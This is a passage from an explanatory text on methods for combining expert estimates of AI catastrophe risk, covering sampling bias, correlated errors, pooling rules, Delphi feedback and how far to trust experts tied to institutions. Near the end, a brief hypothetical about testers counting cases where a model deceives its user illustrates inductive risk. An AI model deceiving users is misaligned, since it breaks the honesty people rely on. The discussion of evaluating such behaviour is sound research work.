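### Different samples and different uses of the scale

Researchers need to rule out differences in who answered before attributing any of these gaps to culture. Brauner and colleagues recruited their German and Chinese participants through personal networks, and the typical German participant was 25. The German participants gave AI an average risk rating of 18, while the 1,100 Germans in the team's larger survey gave the same scenarios 35. The gap between the two German samples is about as large as the gap between Germany and China.

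The Chinese sample also had more women (41 of 60, compared with 21 of 52) and more people with postgraduate degrees (22 compared with 5). Women often give higher risk ratings, so the sex imbalance probably made the national gap look smaller. The difference in education may have made it look larger, if educated people are more positive about AI. In the other comparison, the British participants were on average eight years older than the Gulf participants, and a bachelor's degree was about half as likely to be the highest qualification they had studied for.

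The regional medians for AI researchers have the same problem. People who studied in Asia may be younger than their colleagues or work in different parts of the field, and the medians don't adjust for these differences.

People in different countries may also use the same answer scale differently. In some places they may tend to agree with any statement or avoid the ends of the scale. A translated phrase may also be stronger or weaker than the original. For these reasons, Rahman and colleagues avoided basing conclusions on direct comparisons between their two groups.

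The pattern of answers can rule out some of these habits. Gulf participants' average risk ratings were closer to the middle of the scale than British participants', but their individual answers were more spread out. Avoiding extreme answers could explain the first pattern but would make individual answers less spread out. Careless answers, or more disagreement about what the scenarios meant, could produce both patterns. Chinese participants rated benefits higher and risks lower, which a habit of giving favourable answers could explain but a habit of choosing high numbers could not.

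One remedy is to compare how people rank risks instead of how high they rate them, which Dong and colleagues' public data would allow. This removes the effect of any habit that shifts all of a person's answers equally, but it also removes any real difference in how worried countries are overall. Another remedy is to have everyone first rate the same described event, such as a factory accident that kills ten people, and use those ratings to calibrate their other answers. Asking experts for probabilities also helps, since 10% means the same in every language.

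### National averages and individual worldviews

Even a perfectly measured gap between countries can mislead about the worldviews behind it. Suppose two invented countries, Northland and Southland, each have 100 AI experts who estimate the chance of some catastrophe:

| Country | Egalitarians' average estimate | Hierarchists' average estimate | National average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northland (80 egalitarians, 20 hierarchists) | 20% | 25% | 21% |
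| Southland (20 egalitarians, 80 hierarchists) | 5% | 10% | 9% |

In both countries, egalitarians gave estimates 5 percentage points lower than hierarchists did. But Northland, the more egalitarian country, has an average estimate more than twice as high, so comparing only the national averages could give the false impression that egalitarians worry more about the catastrophe. Northland's experts might all be more worried because their country recently had a serious AI accident.

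Studies that use Geert Hofstede's national culture scores can make this mistake. Hofstede gives each country a single score on each of several dimensions, such as individualism and power distance (how far people accept unequal power). Dong and colleagues found no significant correlation between five of these scores and fear of AI in any of the six jobs. But with only 20 countries, a correlation had to be at least about 0.44 to be significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

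A country-level correlation would not test grid-group theory, whether it was strong or zero, because Douglas's four ways of life describe social groups within a country. Every large country has hierarchical armies, competitive markets and close-knit campaigning groups, and a single national score averages over all of them. Hofstede's individualism also differs from Douglas's, which requires both weak group ties and few binding rules.

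To test the theory across countries, researchers would have to measure worldviews in each country and check whether people who share a worldview stress the same dangers. If Douglas is right, engineers in Chinese and American military laboratories should agree with each other about the most important AI risks more often than they agree with start-up founders from their own countries.

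## How to combine ratings from experts who share biases

Averaging several experts' estimates helps because their mistakes often cancel out. If the right estimate is 15%, and one expert says 23% and another says 9%, the average is 16%, which is closer than either. But averaging can't remove a mistake that they all make. If both experts rely on the same flawed study and say 23%, the average is 23%, and adding more experts who rely on that study won't correct it.

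The "right estimate" here means the probability someone would reach by weighing all the available evidence without bias. Nobody can look it up, so nobody knows how far each expert is from it. Combining risk ratings therefore requires assumptions about the experts' errors, and different assumptions can give very different combined estimates.

### How many independent experts a panel is worth

Suppose a panel has n equally reliable experts. Each expert's error has variance v, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r. The reliability of the average follows in three steps:

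1. The variance of the sum of the errors is n variances of v plus n(n − 1) covariances of rv, or nv + n(n − 1)rv.
2. The average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is the figure from step 1 divided by n². This simplifies to v × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.
3. The average of m independent experts would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number of experts.

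effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

These are the effective numbers for the Delphi study's full panel of 272 and for its smallest group of specialists, the 34 on environmental harm:

| Correlation between errors (r) | 272 experts | 34 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 | 34 |
| 0.01 | 73 | 26 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 13 |
| 0.2 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

With a correlation (r) of 0.2, the larger panel is equivalent to about five independent experts, and the smaller one to nearly as many. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) notes that this effective number cannot exceed 1/r, however many people join. Clemen and Winkler (1985) described such limits as "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

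The figure of 0.2 is an assumption. To measure r, researchers would need to compare the experts' answers with the truth on many questions, which they can't yet do for AI catastrophes but often can in other fields. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, analysed a database of expert judgement studies kept at Delft University of Technology. Correlations between different experts were more common than correlations between one expert's own answers. Where experts were correlated, methods that accounted for the correlation made better forecasts.

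We can't estimate r from the spread of a panel's answers either, because a shared error moves every answer by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged. The 120 Delphi ratings of dangerous capabilities have a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. If they were independent, their average would typically be off by about 2.5 points, and the published interval accounts only for this independent error. If r were 0.2, a shared error of about 13.5 points would raise the typical error of the average to about 14 points.

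Even that calculation assumes the shared error is equally likely to go in either direction. If people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk tend to worry more than their peers, their average rating will be too high by the full difference. Recruiting ten times as many volunteers in the same way wouldn't reduce this error.

Real forecasters gain less from averaging than the simplest theory suggests. In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) found that averaging forecasts from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of professional forecasters gave only a moderate advantage over the individual forecasters. When they simulated crowds of unbiased forecasters, the averages beat most individuals on practically every forecast.

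Recruiting people who make different mistakes can help more than recruiting more people. Suppose a panel has 90 academics and 10 company staff, with a correlation of 0.3 between errors within each group and none between groups. A plain average of the panel is about as accurate as the average of 4.0 independent experts, and a panel of 50 and 50 would raise that number to 6.4. If it's too late to change the panel, giving each group half the weight raises it from 4.0 to 5.9. Neither change would reduce a bias that both groups share.

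### One panel, several answers

Suppose that 100 experts estimate the chance of some AI catastrophe. Eighty of them belong to one group and say 20%, and the other 20 belong to a different group and say 5%. These are the answers from four pooling rules:

| Rule | Each expert counts equally | Each group counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 17% | 12.5% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 15.5% | 10.3% |

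The first row is a linear pool, a weighted average of the probabilities. Weighting each expert equally gives 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%. Saeri and colleagues used this rule for the Delphi study's headline figures. Hartley and French (2020), in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement*, defend linear pools as quick, easy to understand and easy to audit.

Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023) object in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* that an equally weighted average doesn't clearly represent anyone's belief, especially for a one-off event. The 17% average does have one natural interpretation, as the probability you would hold if you planned to pick one of the 100 experts at random and adopt their estimate. This makes sense if you think each expert is equally likely to be the one who is right.

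Giving each group equal weight makes sense if members of a group share nearly all their errors, because 80 people then provide little more evidence than 20. It also assumes that both groups are equally reliable. Wilson and colleagues give a reason to move toward equal weights, which is to stop a subgroup from dominating the result just because more of its members are present.

When each group gets equal weight, the average depends on how the analyst draws the groups. Splitting the 80 experts into university staff and think-tank staff would create three groups and raise the average from 12.5% to 15% without anyone changing their mind. Equal weight per group can also give a few people great influence. If the Delphi study had weighted its six types of employer equally, each of the nine people from frontier AI companies would have counted 11 times as much as each of the 102 from universities.

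Saeri and colleagues suggest that reweighting could make a future panel more representative of stakeholder groups. Reweighting requires a target share for each group, but nobody has a census of AI experts to show what share should come from companies.

The second row of the table uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25, and 5% to odds of about 0.053. For two equally weighted groups, the geometric mean of the odds is the square root of 0.25 × 0.053, or about 0.115, which is a probability of 10.3%. With equal weight per expert, the pooled odds are 0.25 to the power of 0.8 times 0.053 to the power of 0.2, which is a probability of 15.5%.

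Taking the geometric mean of odds is the same as averaging their logarithms, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls perhaps the most natural way to think about this rule. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets it as averaging the experts' evidence. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), the rule is exactly right when, for example, two experts report the same evidence. AI experts often rely on the same papers and test results, but if they relied on nothing else, they should disagree less than they do.

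If each group had independent evidence, averaging their estimates would be a mistake. Someone who started at 50% should instead multiply the two groups' odds, which gives a probability of only 1.3%, because both groups found evidence against the catastrophe. But the result depends heavily on the starting point. If everyone began at 10%, the first group's evidence raised its estimate and the second group's lowered it, and combining the evidence gives 10.6%.

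A milder version of this idea, called extremizing, moves the pooled estimate further from 50%. *Every pooling rule has its world* cites studies in which extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments. It would be risky for forecasts of AI catastrophes, because if experts agree due to a shared bias, extremizing counts their agreement as extra evidence and makes the error worse.

The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging odds matters most when some estimates are tiny. If the 20 dissenters said 0.1% instead of 5%, the linear pool with equal weight per expert would fall only from 17% to 16%, while the geometric mean would fall from 15.5% to 7.7%. A single expert who says 0% makes the geometric mean zero. An analyst can replace the zero with a small number, but the result then depends on which number they choose.

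The choice of averaging method can change the combined estimate a lot. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the two groups ended with median estimates of 20% and 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. The average of the two is 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%.

Mathematically, no pooling method is safe in every situation. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) compares pooling rules with an ideal forecaster who knows how each expert's information relates to the truth. With many experts, no rule is guaranteed to come closer to that ideal than always answering 50%. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) studies a decision-maker who understands each source separately but doesn't know how the sources are correlated. When there are two actions to choose from and two possible states of the world, the safest strategy is to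 use one source and ignore the rest.

These results cover the worst case, and pooling usually does better. But to justify its headline figure, a panel has to argue that its formula's assumptions fit its experts, not just say that it used the correct formula.

### Weighting experts by past performance

Roger Cooke's "classical model" gives more weight to experts who have done well on similar questions. The organizers ask calibration questions whose answers they know and the experts don't. For each question, an expert usually gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of two scores. One measures how well the true answers fit the expert's stated probabilities. The other measures how narrow the ranges are, so an expert can't do well just by giving huge ranges.

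*Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts* (Hartley and French, 2021) describes a British study in which 14 experts assessed the effects of a future volcanic eruption like that of Laki in Iceland in 1783–84. The organizers tested the experts' calibration with eight questions about the historical eruption, such as the area its lava covered. The true answer fell outside the experts' 90% ranges 64% of the time, rather than the expected 10% or so. Cooke's method gave three experts weights of 53%, 31% and 16%, and gave the other 11 no weight.

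This result is typical, since the method often gives most experts no weight. French has suggested people may see this as undemocratic. But the method has a good record, with over 80 studies in Cooke's database and many publications supporting its results. If a profession has trained its members to be overconfident, calibration questions can expose the overconfidence without any discussion of their motives.

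For AI catastrophes, the main weakness is that suitable calibration questions are hard to find. The organizers could ask experts to forecast next year's AI test scores, reported incidents or the length of software tasks that AI will complete. But Hartley and French stress that calibration questions must come from the same domain as the questions being studied. An expert can forecast AI's software skills very well and still know little about how a democracy collapses.

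Performance weights also can't remove a bias that every expert shares, because they only move influence from one expert to another. Hartley and French's own method adjusts the answers instead. If an expert's past ranges have been consistently too narrow, it widens their new ones before combining them with the other experts' ranges. Some people object that the adjusted forecast is no longer the expert's, so the expert can't be held accountable for it. For AI catastrophes, the adjustment would again depend on calibration questions that may not be relevant.

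Other methods learn the weights as outcomes arrive. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes one that can benefit even from experts who are reliably wrong, by learning to do the opposite of what they advise. But such methods need many decisions with visible results, and the catastrophes in the Delphi study have no past cases. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) proves that the number of past cases needed to learn a nearly optimal rule can grow exponentially with the number of experts when the correlations between them are unknown.

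### Models with a term for each group

Wilson and colleagues offer a method that needs no calibration questions and is designed for Delphi studies. In their three-level model, each expert's probability varies around their group's probability, which in turn varies around the overall probability that the analyst wants to estimate. The model therefore allows experts in the same group to resemble each other more than experts from different groups. It builds on earlier multi-level models, such as the one in *Combining Expert Opinions in Prior Elicitation* (Albert, Donnet and colleagues, 2012).

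A simplified version shows how this affects the weights:

weight on a group's average = 1 / (variance between groups + variance within the group / number of members)

Suppose now that 20% and 5% are the average estimates of the groups of 80 and 20 experts, and that estimates within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the analyst expects a standard deviation of only 1 point between groups, the larger group gets 73% of the weight, and the pooled estimate is 15.9%. If the analyst expects a standard deviation of 10 points between groups, the weights are almost equal and the pooled estimate is 12.6%. The 15-point gap fits the second assumption much better. But two groups provide little evidence about how much groups usually differ, so the analyst's initial assumption still matters.

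Wilson and colleagues tested a version of the model for quantities on data from a study in which 11 experts assessed leaks and erosion in dams. They grouped the experts into seven consultants, two utility engineers and two academics. They scored forecasts on questions with known answers, giving higher scores to forecasts that put more probability near the truth. The best individual scored −2.78, an equally weighted pool −1.70 and the model −0.68. They illustrated the version for one-off events by estimating whether a pump would fail in a flash flood, but a single event can't show how accurate a method is.

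Experts can also be grouped by something other than employer. Wilson and colleagues recommend grouping them by the reasons they give, which a Delphi study already collects. Hartley and French group them by how similar their answers to calibration questions are. In the volcano study, this produced three groups of four experts and two groups of one. The model gave the two experts who were grouped alone more influence than their peers because they seemed to be thinking differently. Grouping by reasons or answers could reveal AI experts who think alike even though they work for different kinds of employer.

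The main weakness of Wilson and colleagues' model for AI catastrophes is its assumption that the experts' probabilities centre on the true one. If every group's estimates are double what they should be, the model's estimate will also be about twice as high as it should be. Wilson and colleagues interpret the result for quantities as a description of what the population of experts believes, which is a safer reading when nobody can check the answers.

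### Several sets of shared answers

All of these methods produce a single estimate. Cultural consensus models can produce several by identifying groups whose members share a set of answers.

The anthropologist A. Kimball Romney and his colleagues introduced the approach in 1986 to study a community's knowledge when the researcher doesn't know the right answers. Their model infers an answer key from the answers people tend to agree on, and treats those who agree with others more often as more knowledgeable. Later versions allow for several keys and estimate which one each person is using.

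Gürkan and Suchow (2024), in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, applied a version that infers the number of keys from the data. It used the answers of 2,105 American adults to 62 questions in a survey from September 2021. They found four "cultures". These are their shared answers to three of the most divisive questions, on a scale from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive):

| Culture | People | Less personal interaction because of AI | Automation of manufacturing jobs | Trust in universities to set standards for AI |
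|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,217 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 504 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 218 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 166 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Age, gender and location were weak predictors of a person's culture, so grouping people by them would have missed most of the pattern. But cultures 3 and 4 gave answers near opposite ends of the scale on all three questions. They may be general pessimists and optimists, or people who tend to choose the first or last option, rather than cultures in the usual sense.

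This kind of model could identify one group on an expert panel that shares an estimate of 20% and another that shares an estimate of 5%, which is more informative than a single estimate of 17%. The experts would need to answer many of the same questions, and they should do so before seeing each other's answers.

Gürkan and Suchow acknowledge that agreement isn't the same as accuracy, which is the central difficulty for risks without a track record. In the example, a model that assumes a single answer key would treat the 20 dissenters as less knowledgeable and move the answer closer to 20%. In a profession with a shared bias, the people who express that bias most consistently would seem to know the most. A model with several answer keys doesn't assume that the majority is correct, but it can't show which group is closer to the truth.

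### Whether Delphi feedback removes bias or spreads it

The feedback in a Delphi study can change the ratings before anyone pools them. Saeri and colleagues argue that this feedback lets experts learn from one another, clears up disagreements caused by misread definitions, and reduces the pressure to conform or defer to senior people. The last claim is plausible because the comments are anonymous, so nobody can tell which came from a famous professor.

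However, experts can still defer to the majority. Suppose that after seeing the results, every expert in the example moves halfway to the panel's average of 17%. The larger group moves from 20% to 18.5%, and the smaller one from 5% to 11%. The overall average is still 17%, so it is no more accurate, but the experts seem to agree much more. Weighting the two groups equally now gives 14.75% instead of 12.5%, so it no longer restores the smaller group's original influence.

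Feedback could also make the average more accurate. If one of the 20 dissenters pointed out a safeguard that the others didn't know about, the larger group might move a long way towards 5%. But an argument that merely sounds good could move it just as far. Wilson and colleagues conclude that once experts have shared information between rounds, it is no longer reasonable to treat their judgments as independent.

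Saeri and colleagues didn't test which of these effects was stronger. In later rounds, their survey form filled in each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. That probably limited both conformity and learning.

An experiment could test whether experts in a Delphi study change their answers because of others' reasons or to conform. After the first round, researchers could randomly assign experts to see only the distribution of answers, only the reasons, or neither. If those who saw only the distribution changed their answers as much as those who saw only the reasons, conformity would be the more likely explanation. Including some questions whose answers would soon be known would show whether the changes made experts more accurate. Without such an experiment, a Delphi study should at least report the first-round average alongside the final one,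 since the first-round answers are the closest it has to independent judgments.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that their method could not. The eight-week collaboration on AI risk gives little reason to expect this, since its two groups hardly changed their views.

### Asking for probabilities and values separately

No pooling rule can fix a rating that mixes a forecast with a value judgment. Ana and Ben both saw a 20% chance of authoritarian rule, but because their values differed, Ana gave a rating of 20% and Ben gave 0%.

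If a survey asked separately how likely the event is and how bad it would be, the analyst could pool the probabilities, since Ana and Ben are estimating the same thing and their errors might cancel. Averaging their values is harder to justify because there may be no correct answer. It would be better to show the result under each set of values. If Ana thinks the event is as bad as a million deaths and Ben thinks it's as bad as 100,000, a pooled probability of 20% is equivalent to 200,000 expected deaths for Ana and 20,000 for Ben. A government could then apply its own values to the pooled probability.

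Saeri and colleagues draw a similar distinction between other parts of their survey. They describe disagreement about who is vulnerable to AI risks as largely factual, and disagreement about who is responsible for addressing them as largely about values.

The drawback is that the survey could get long. The Delphi study covered 24 risks and ten kinds of harm, so asking about one event for each combination would take 240 probabilities, in addition to any questions about values. A realistic survey would ask about two or three events per risk. Choosing them also involves values, because an organizer who cares most about deaths may pick different events from one who cares most about democracy. But readers could at least see which events the organizers had chosen.

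### Publishing results by group

If a study publishes its results by group, readers can check whether the conclusion depends on who was on the panel. In the example, if the larger group gets a share w of the weight, the estimate is 5% + 15% × w. This is above 10%, the reference level in the Delphi study, whenever w is more than one third. Readers can't work this out from the 17% average alone.

The strongest reason to leave out group labels is that readers may use them to choose the experts they like. A company lobbying against regulation could quote the 5% and a campaign group the 20%, each dismissing the other figure because of who gave it. Kahan's theory predicts this, since people tend to trust experts who seem to share their values. Labels also make it easy to discount an expert's estimate because of their employer without considering whether that is a good reason.

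Even when the labels are hidden, readers can quote selectively by choosing between whole studies. They can cite the UCL survey for a low extinction figure or the survey by Grace and colleagues for a higher one. Organizers can make this harder by announcing their pooling rule before collecting any answers, then publishing the result of that rule first, with the alternatives beside it. Anyone who quoted only the 5% would then omit a headline figure that the organizers could not have chosen to suit the results.

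Averages for small groups, such as the Delphi panel's nine frontier company staff, are imprecise, and colleagues might be able to guess who gave an unusual answer. The organizers could combine small groups or publish results only for groups of at least ten.

Organizers could also group experts by their forecasts, reporting one average for those who expect AI to exceed human abilities within ten years and another for those who don't. Readers would still have to decide which group to believe, but they could use evidence about AI progress, which an employer label doesn't provide.

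## How far to trust experts whose judgments match their institutions

Suppose a researcher at an AI company calls the risk of some catastrophe low, and a researcher at a safety organization calls it high. A listener who knows where they work could ignore both, reasoning that each would have said the same thing whatever the truth. Or the listener could disregard the employers and consider only the arguments, since an influence on a belief isn't evidence that the belief is wrong. A third option is to use the employers as information about how reliable each statement is, and trust it somewhat more or less as a result.

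### Ignoring the expert

Many people already ignore the judgments of AI company leaders. One reader of Benjamin Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* replied that AI chief executives' statements about when general AI will arrive are weak evidence, just as we don't take tobacco executives very seriously on the safety of tobacco. The reader recommended forecasters and AI experts outside the companies instead.

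Philosophers have a similar worry about their own opinions. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) discusses G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. Cohen later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements true by definition and statements whose truth depends on the world. Those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

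Vavova calls an influence on a belief irrelevant if it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. An engineer's job at an AI company has no bearing on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, although it may give the engineer evidence about that question.

A listener who ignored everyone whose beliefs were partly shaped by irrelevant influences would have nobody left to listen to, because upbringing and education affect almost everything people think. Such influences also helped shape the listener's own suspicion of AI companies.

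Cohen's story also doesn't show that his opinion was worthless. His opinion depended on which school he attended, but it might also have depended on the truth, just as a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high still rises when the room gets warmer.

### Whether an influence is evidence of error

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people with good reasons for a belief needn't worry about how they came to hold it. If their upbringing led them to believe what the evidence supports, they were lucky. Vavova objects that this would let people ignore even the most damning evidence of their own mistakes. If you learn that someone hypnotized you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should doubt it, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital.

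Roger White took a more moderate view in "You Just Believe That Because…" (2010), arguing that learning about an irrelevant influence should worry people only because it draws attention to something else, such as disagreement. On this view, company researchers should be troubled that other informed people disagree with them, but their employer's influence gives them no additional reason to worry. Vavova replies that an influence can be worrying even when nobody disagrees, as it would be if a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same opinion.

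Vavova's own account starts from a thought experiment. You watch a video, then read data on whether pets help chronically ill patients, and find the data compelling. The experimenters then tell you that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that pushed them towards one reading of the data, and that all of them found the data compelling. You should now be less confident, because there is a good chance that you saw the cues. Looking at the data again and concluding that you were lucky enough to read them correctly would not help.

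Vavova puts the chance that you saw the cues at about 50%, but it should be higher if you found the data compelling. If half the people who saw the ordinary video also found the data compelling, then two-thirds of everyone who found it compelling had seen the cues.

From this example, Vavova derives the principle that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. Under a stricter principle, people should revise a belief unless they have independent reason to think they are reliable. White and Vavova both reject the stricter principle because nobody can show, without relying on any of their own beliefs, that they aren't the victim of total deception.

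Cohen did have an independent reason for doubt. He regarded the two schools as equally good, yet their graduates disagreed. At least one group was therefore mistaken, and it could have been his. He would have had less reason to worry if he had known that Harvard's professors were more charismatic and swayed their students more.

By this standard, a company researcher can't dismiss safety researchers as biased merely because their risk estimates seem too high to the researcher. But the researcher could point out that company staff have tested models that outsiders haven't seen. A safety researcher could reply that their own salary doesn't depend on selling the models. A listener can check both reasons without first deciding how high the risk is, by asking whether the tests are relevant to the catastrophe in question and whether the safety organization would lose its grants if the danger turned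 out to be small.

Some philosophers think that two people can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence. The sceptics and the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, for example, may both have started from reasonable assumptions. Vavova replies that people can still violate their own standards, and that an irrelevant influence may be a sign that they have. Suppose an expert dismisses theoretical arguments for an AI catastrophe because nobody has observed such a catastrophe, but accepts an equally theoretical argument that AI will cure most diseases. The expert is applying two standards, and if the inconsistency also suits their employer, a listener has reason to suspect bias.

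Vavova doesn't say how much people should revise their beliefs, because that depends on how strong the influence is and how good the evidence for it is. Someone who can estimate how often each kind of expert is right can use probability theory to calculate the amount.

### Adjusting by degree

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a statement supports one possibility over another. It is the probability of hearing the statement if the first possibility is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means the statement supports neither possibility over the other.

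Suppose that experts at AI companies call a risk low with probability 0.9 when it is low and 0.6 when it is high. Experts at safety organizations lean equally far the other way:

| Statement | Probability if the risk is low | Probability if the risk is high | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company expert says "low" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 for low risk |
| Company expert says "high" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 for high risk |
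| Safety expert says "high" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 for high risk |
| Safety expert says "low" | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 for low risk |

A listener who thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high has odds of 1 to 4. If a company expert says "low", the listener should divide those odds by 1.5, which reduces the chance to 14%. If the expert says "high" instead, the listener should multiply the original odds by 4, which raises the chance to 50%. If a safety expert gives the judgment, "high" raises the chance from 20% to 27% and "low" reduces it to 6%.

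If the listener hears from both experts, and their errors are independent, the results are:

| Company expert | Safety expert | Chance that the risk is high |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | "High" | 20% |
| "High" | "Low" | 20% |
| "High" | "High" | 60% |
| "Low" | "Low" | 4% |

When both experts say what people expect of their institutions, the listener has no reason to change their estimate of the risk, because that outcome has a 54% chance whether the risk is low or high. The listener learns much more when one expert departs from their institution's usual view and agrees with the other.

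Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI experts, so a listener also has to allow for being wrong about them. Suppose the listener thinks there is an even chance that company experts say "low" 90% of the time regardless of the evidence. The ratio for "low" then falls from 1.5 to 1.2, and the ratio for "high" from 4 to 2.5. Doubts about an expert's reliability reduce the weight of their judgment, but it keeps some weight unless the listener is certain that it is unrelated to the truth.

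The listener also needs to know which statements serve the institution's interests. A company's warning about its own product seems to go against those interests, but it may also advertise the product's power. If company experts said "high" 30% of the time when the risk was low, the ratio for "high" would be only 1.3.

### When institutions choose people by their views

Hiring alone can produce lopsided figures like these without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 1,000 researchers form their opinions before anyone employs them, and that whether the risk is high or low, 700 of them judge it correctly and 300 get it wrong. Any one researcher is then about 2.3 times as likely to hold an opinion if it is true as if it is false.

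Now suppose that researchers who think the risk is low are six times as likely to join a company as those who think it is high. Among company staff, 93% will think the risk is low if it is low, and 72% will still think it is low if it is high. The ratio for "low" falls from 2.3 to 1.3, while the ratio for "high" rises to 4.2.

Everyone in this example is unbiased, and the company's staff judged the evidence as well as everyone else did. An employee's answer of "low" is still weaker evidence because the listener could have guessed it from where the person works. If the company hired only people who thought the risk was low, even a hundred employees giving that answer would add no information. The listener would learn more by asking the whole field, or by surveying people before they choose their employers.

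People who change their minds after joining are more informative, since selection can't explain the change. But they may not stay. Suppose a company hires 100 people who think the risk is low. If the risk is high, 30 of them discover this and resign. If it is low, only 5 change their minds and resign. The remaining staff will all say "low" in both cases, so the evidence is in the number of resignations and the reasons people give for them. The same can happen at a safety organization if staff who decide that the danger is small leave. Surveys of current staff would miss both groups.

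### How much evidence is enough

The company and safety experts in the first table might agree about the evidence. In a standard statistical model of detection, their figures fit two people who are equally good at telling high risks from low ones but need different amounts of evidence before they say "high".

Experts may have good reasons to differ. Someone who thinks that missing a real danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm should call a risk high once its probability exceeds 5%. Someone who thinks it is 4 times as bad should call the risk high only once its probability exceeds 20%. If both put the probability at 10%, the first will call the risk high and the second will call it low.

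In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgments. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must decide whether it is strong enough to accept the hypothesis, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, which is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

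Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and leave the decisions to other people. One hypothesis may bear on many decisions, and a mistake that does little harm in one can be disastrous in another, so no single threshold for accepting it suits them all. This is a good reason to ask AI experts for probabilities instead of words like "low" and "high".

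Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 10% must accept that 10% is the right figure, and again decide whether the evidence for it is good enough.

Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, later showed that the problem begins earlier, when scientists classify ambiguous data. In one of her examples, pathologists studying whether dioxins cause cancer in rats classified the same slides of liver tissue differently. Counting a doubtful slide as a tumour risks a false alarm, and not counting it risks missing a real danger.

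AI testers also have to decide whether to count ambiguous cases. Suppose a model clearly deceives its user in 5 of 100 test conversations and arguably does so in another 20. One tester could report a deception rate of 5% and another 25%, and a risk estimate based on either figure would reflect the tester's values as well as the data.

Heather Douglas's solution is to let values help decide how much evidence is enough, but not count as evidence themselves. A tester who counts doubtful cases as deception because missing a deceptive model would be disastrous is using values properly. A tester who concludes that a model is probably honest because new regulation would be disastrous is misusing values as evidence, and so is a campaigner who thinks extinction is likely because it would be terrible.

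Some of the match between experts' judgments and their institutions may therefore be legitimate. In the survey about low-dose radiation, scientists answered separately which model they believed and which one safety rules should use, so readers could tell their beliefs from their caution. AI testers could similarly report the 5 clear cases and the 20 doubtful ones separately.

The rule is hard to enforce, because experts can set the threshold for evidence to get the answer they want. A company could demand near-certainty before concluding that its own model is dangerous but accept weak evidence that a rival's is. Testers could prevent much of this by publishing their criteria before they see any results.

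### Which of Goldman's tests work for AI

Most people who have to choose between AI experts can't judge the technical evidence themselves. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use instead:

- how well each expert argues against the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- how other experts rate them, including their formal credentials
- what interests and biases they have
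- how often they have been right before

Laypeople usually can't tell whether the premises of a technical argument are true, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. This is some evidence that the first expert knows more, though Goldman warns that skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are. The test may not favor either side in the AI debate, since each side in the adversarial collaboration could summarize the other's arguments well.

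Credentials don't separate the two sides either. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but LeCun thinks such fears are overstated.

Counting heads is less reliable than it looks. Goldman shows that when a second expert agrees with a first, the listener should multiply the first expert's likelihood ratio by this fraction:

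chance that the second agrees when the first is right / chance that the second agrees when the first is wrong

A disciple who repeats everything a guru says adds no evidence, because the chance that they agree when the guru is right, divided by the chance that they agree when the guru is wrong, is 1. The same is true of someone who agrees with the guru 80% of the time whether the guru is right or wrong. Someone who agrees with another expert 80% of the time when that expert is right and 40% of the time when that expert is wrong would double the weight of the evidence.

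A layperson needs to know how the experts reached their opinions. For example, most of the safety researchers in Field's survey had taken part in the same fellowship, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who formed their views independently. The same goes for company staff who learned their views from one another.

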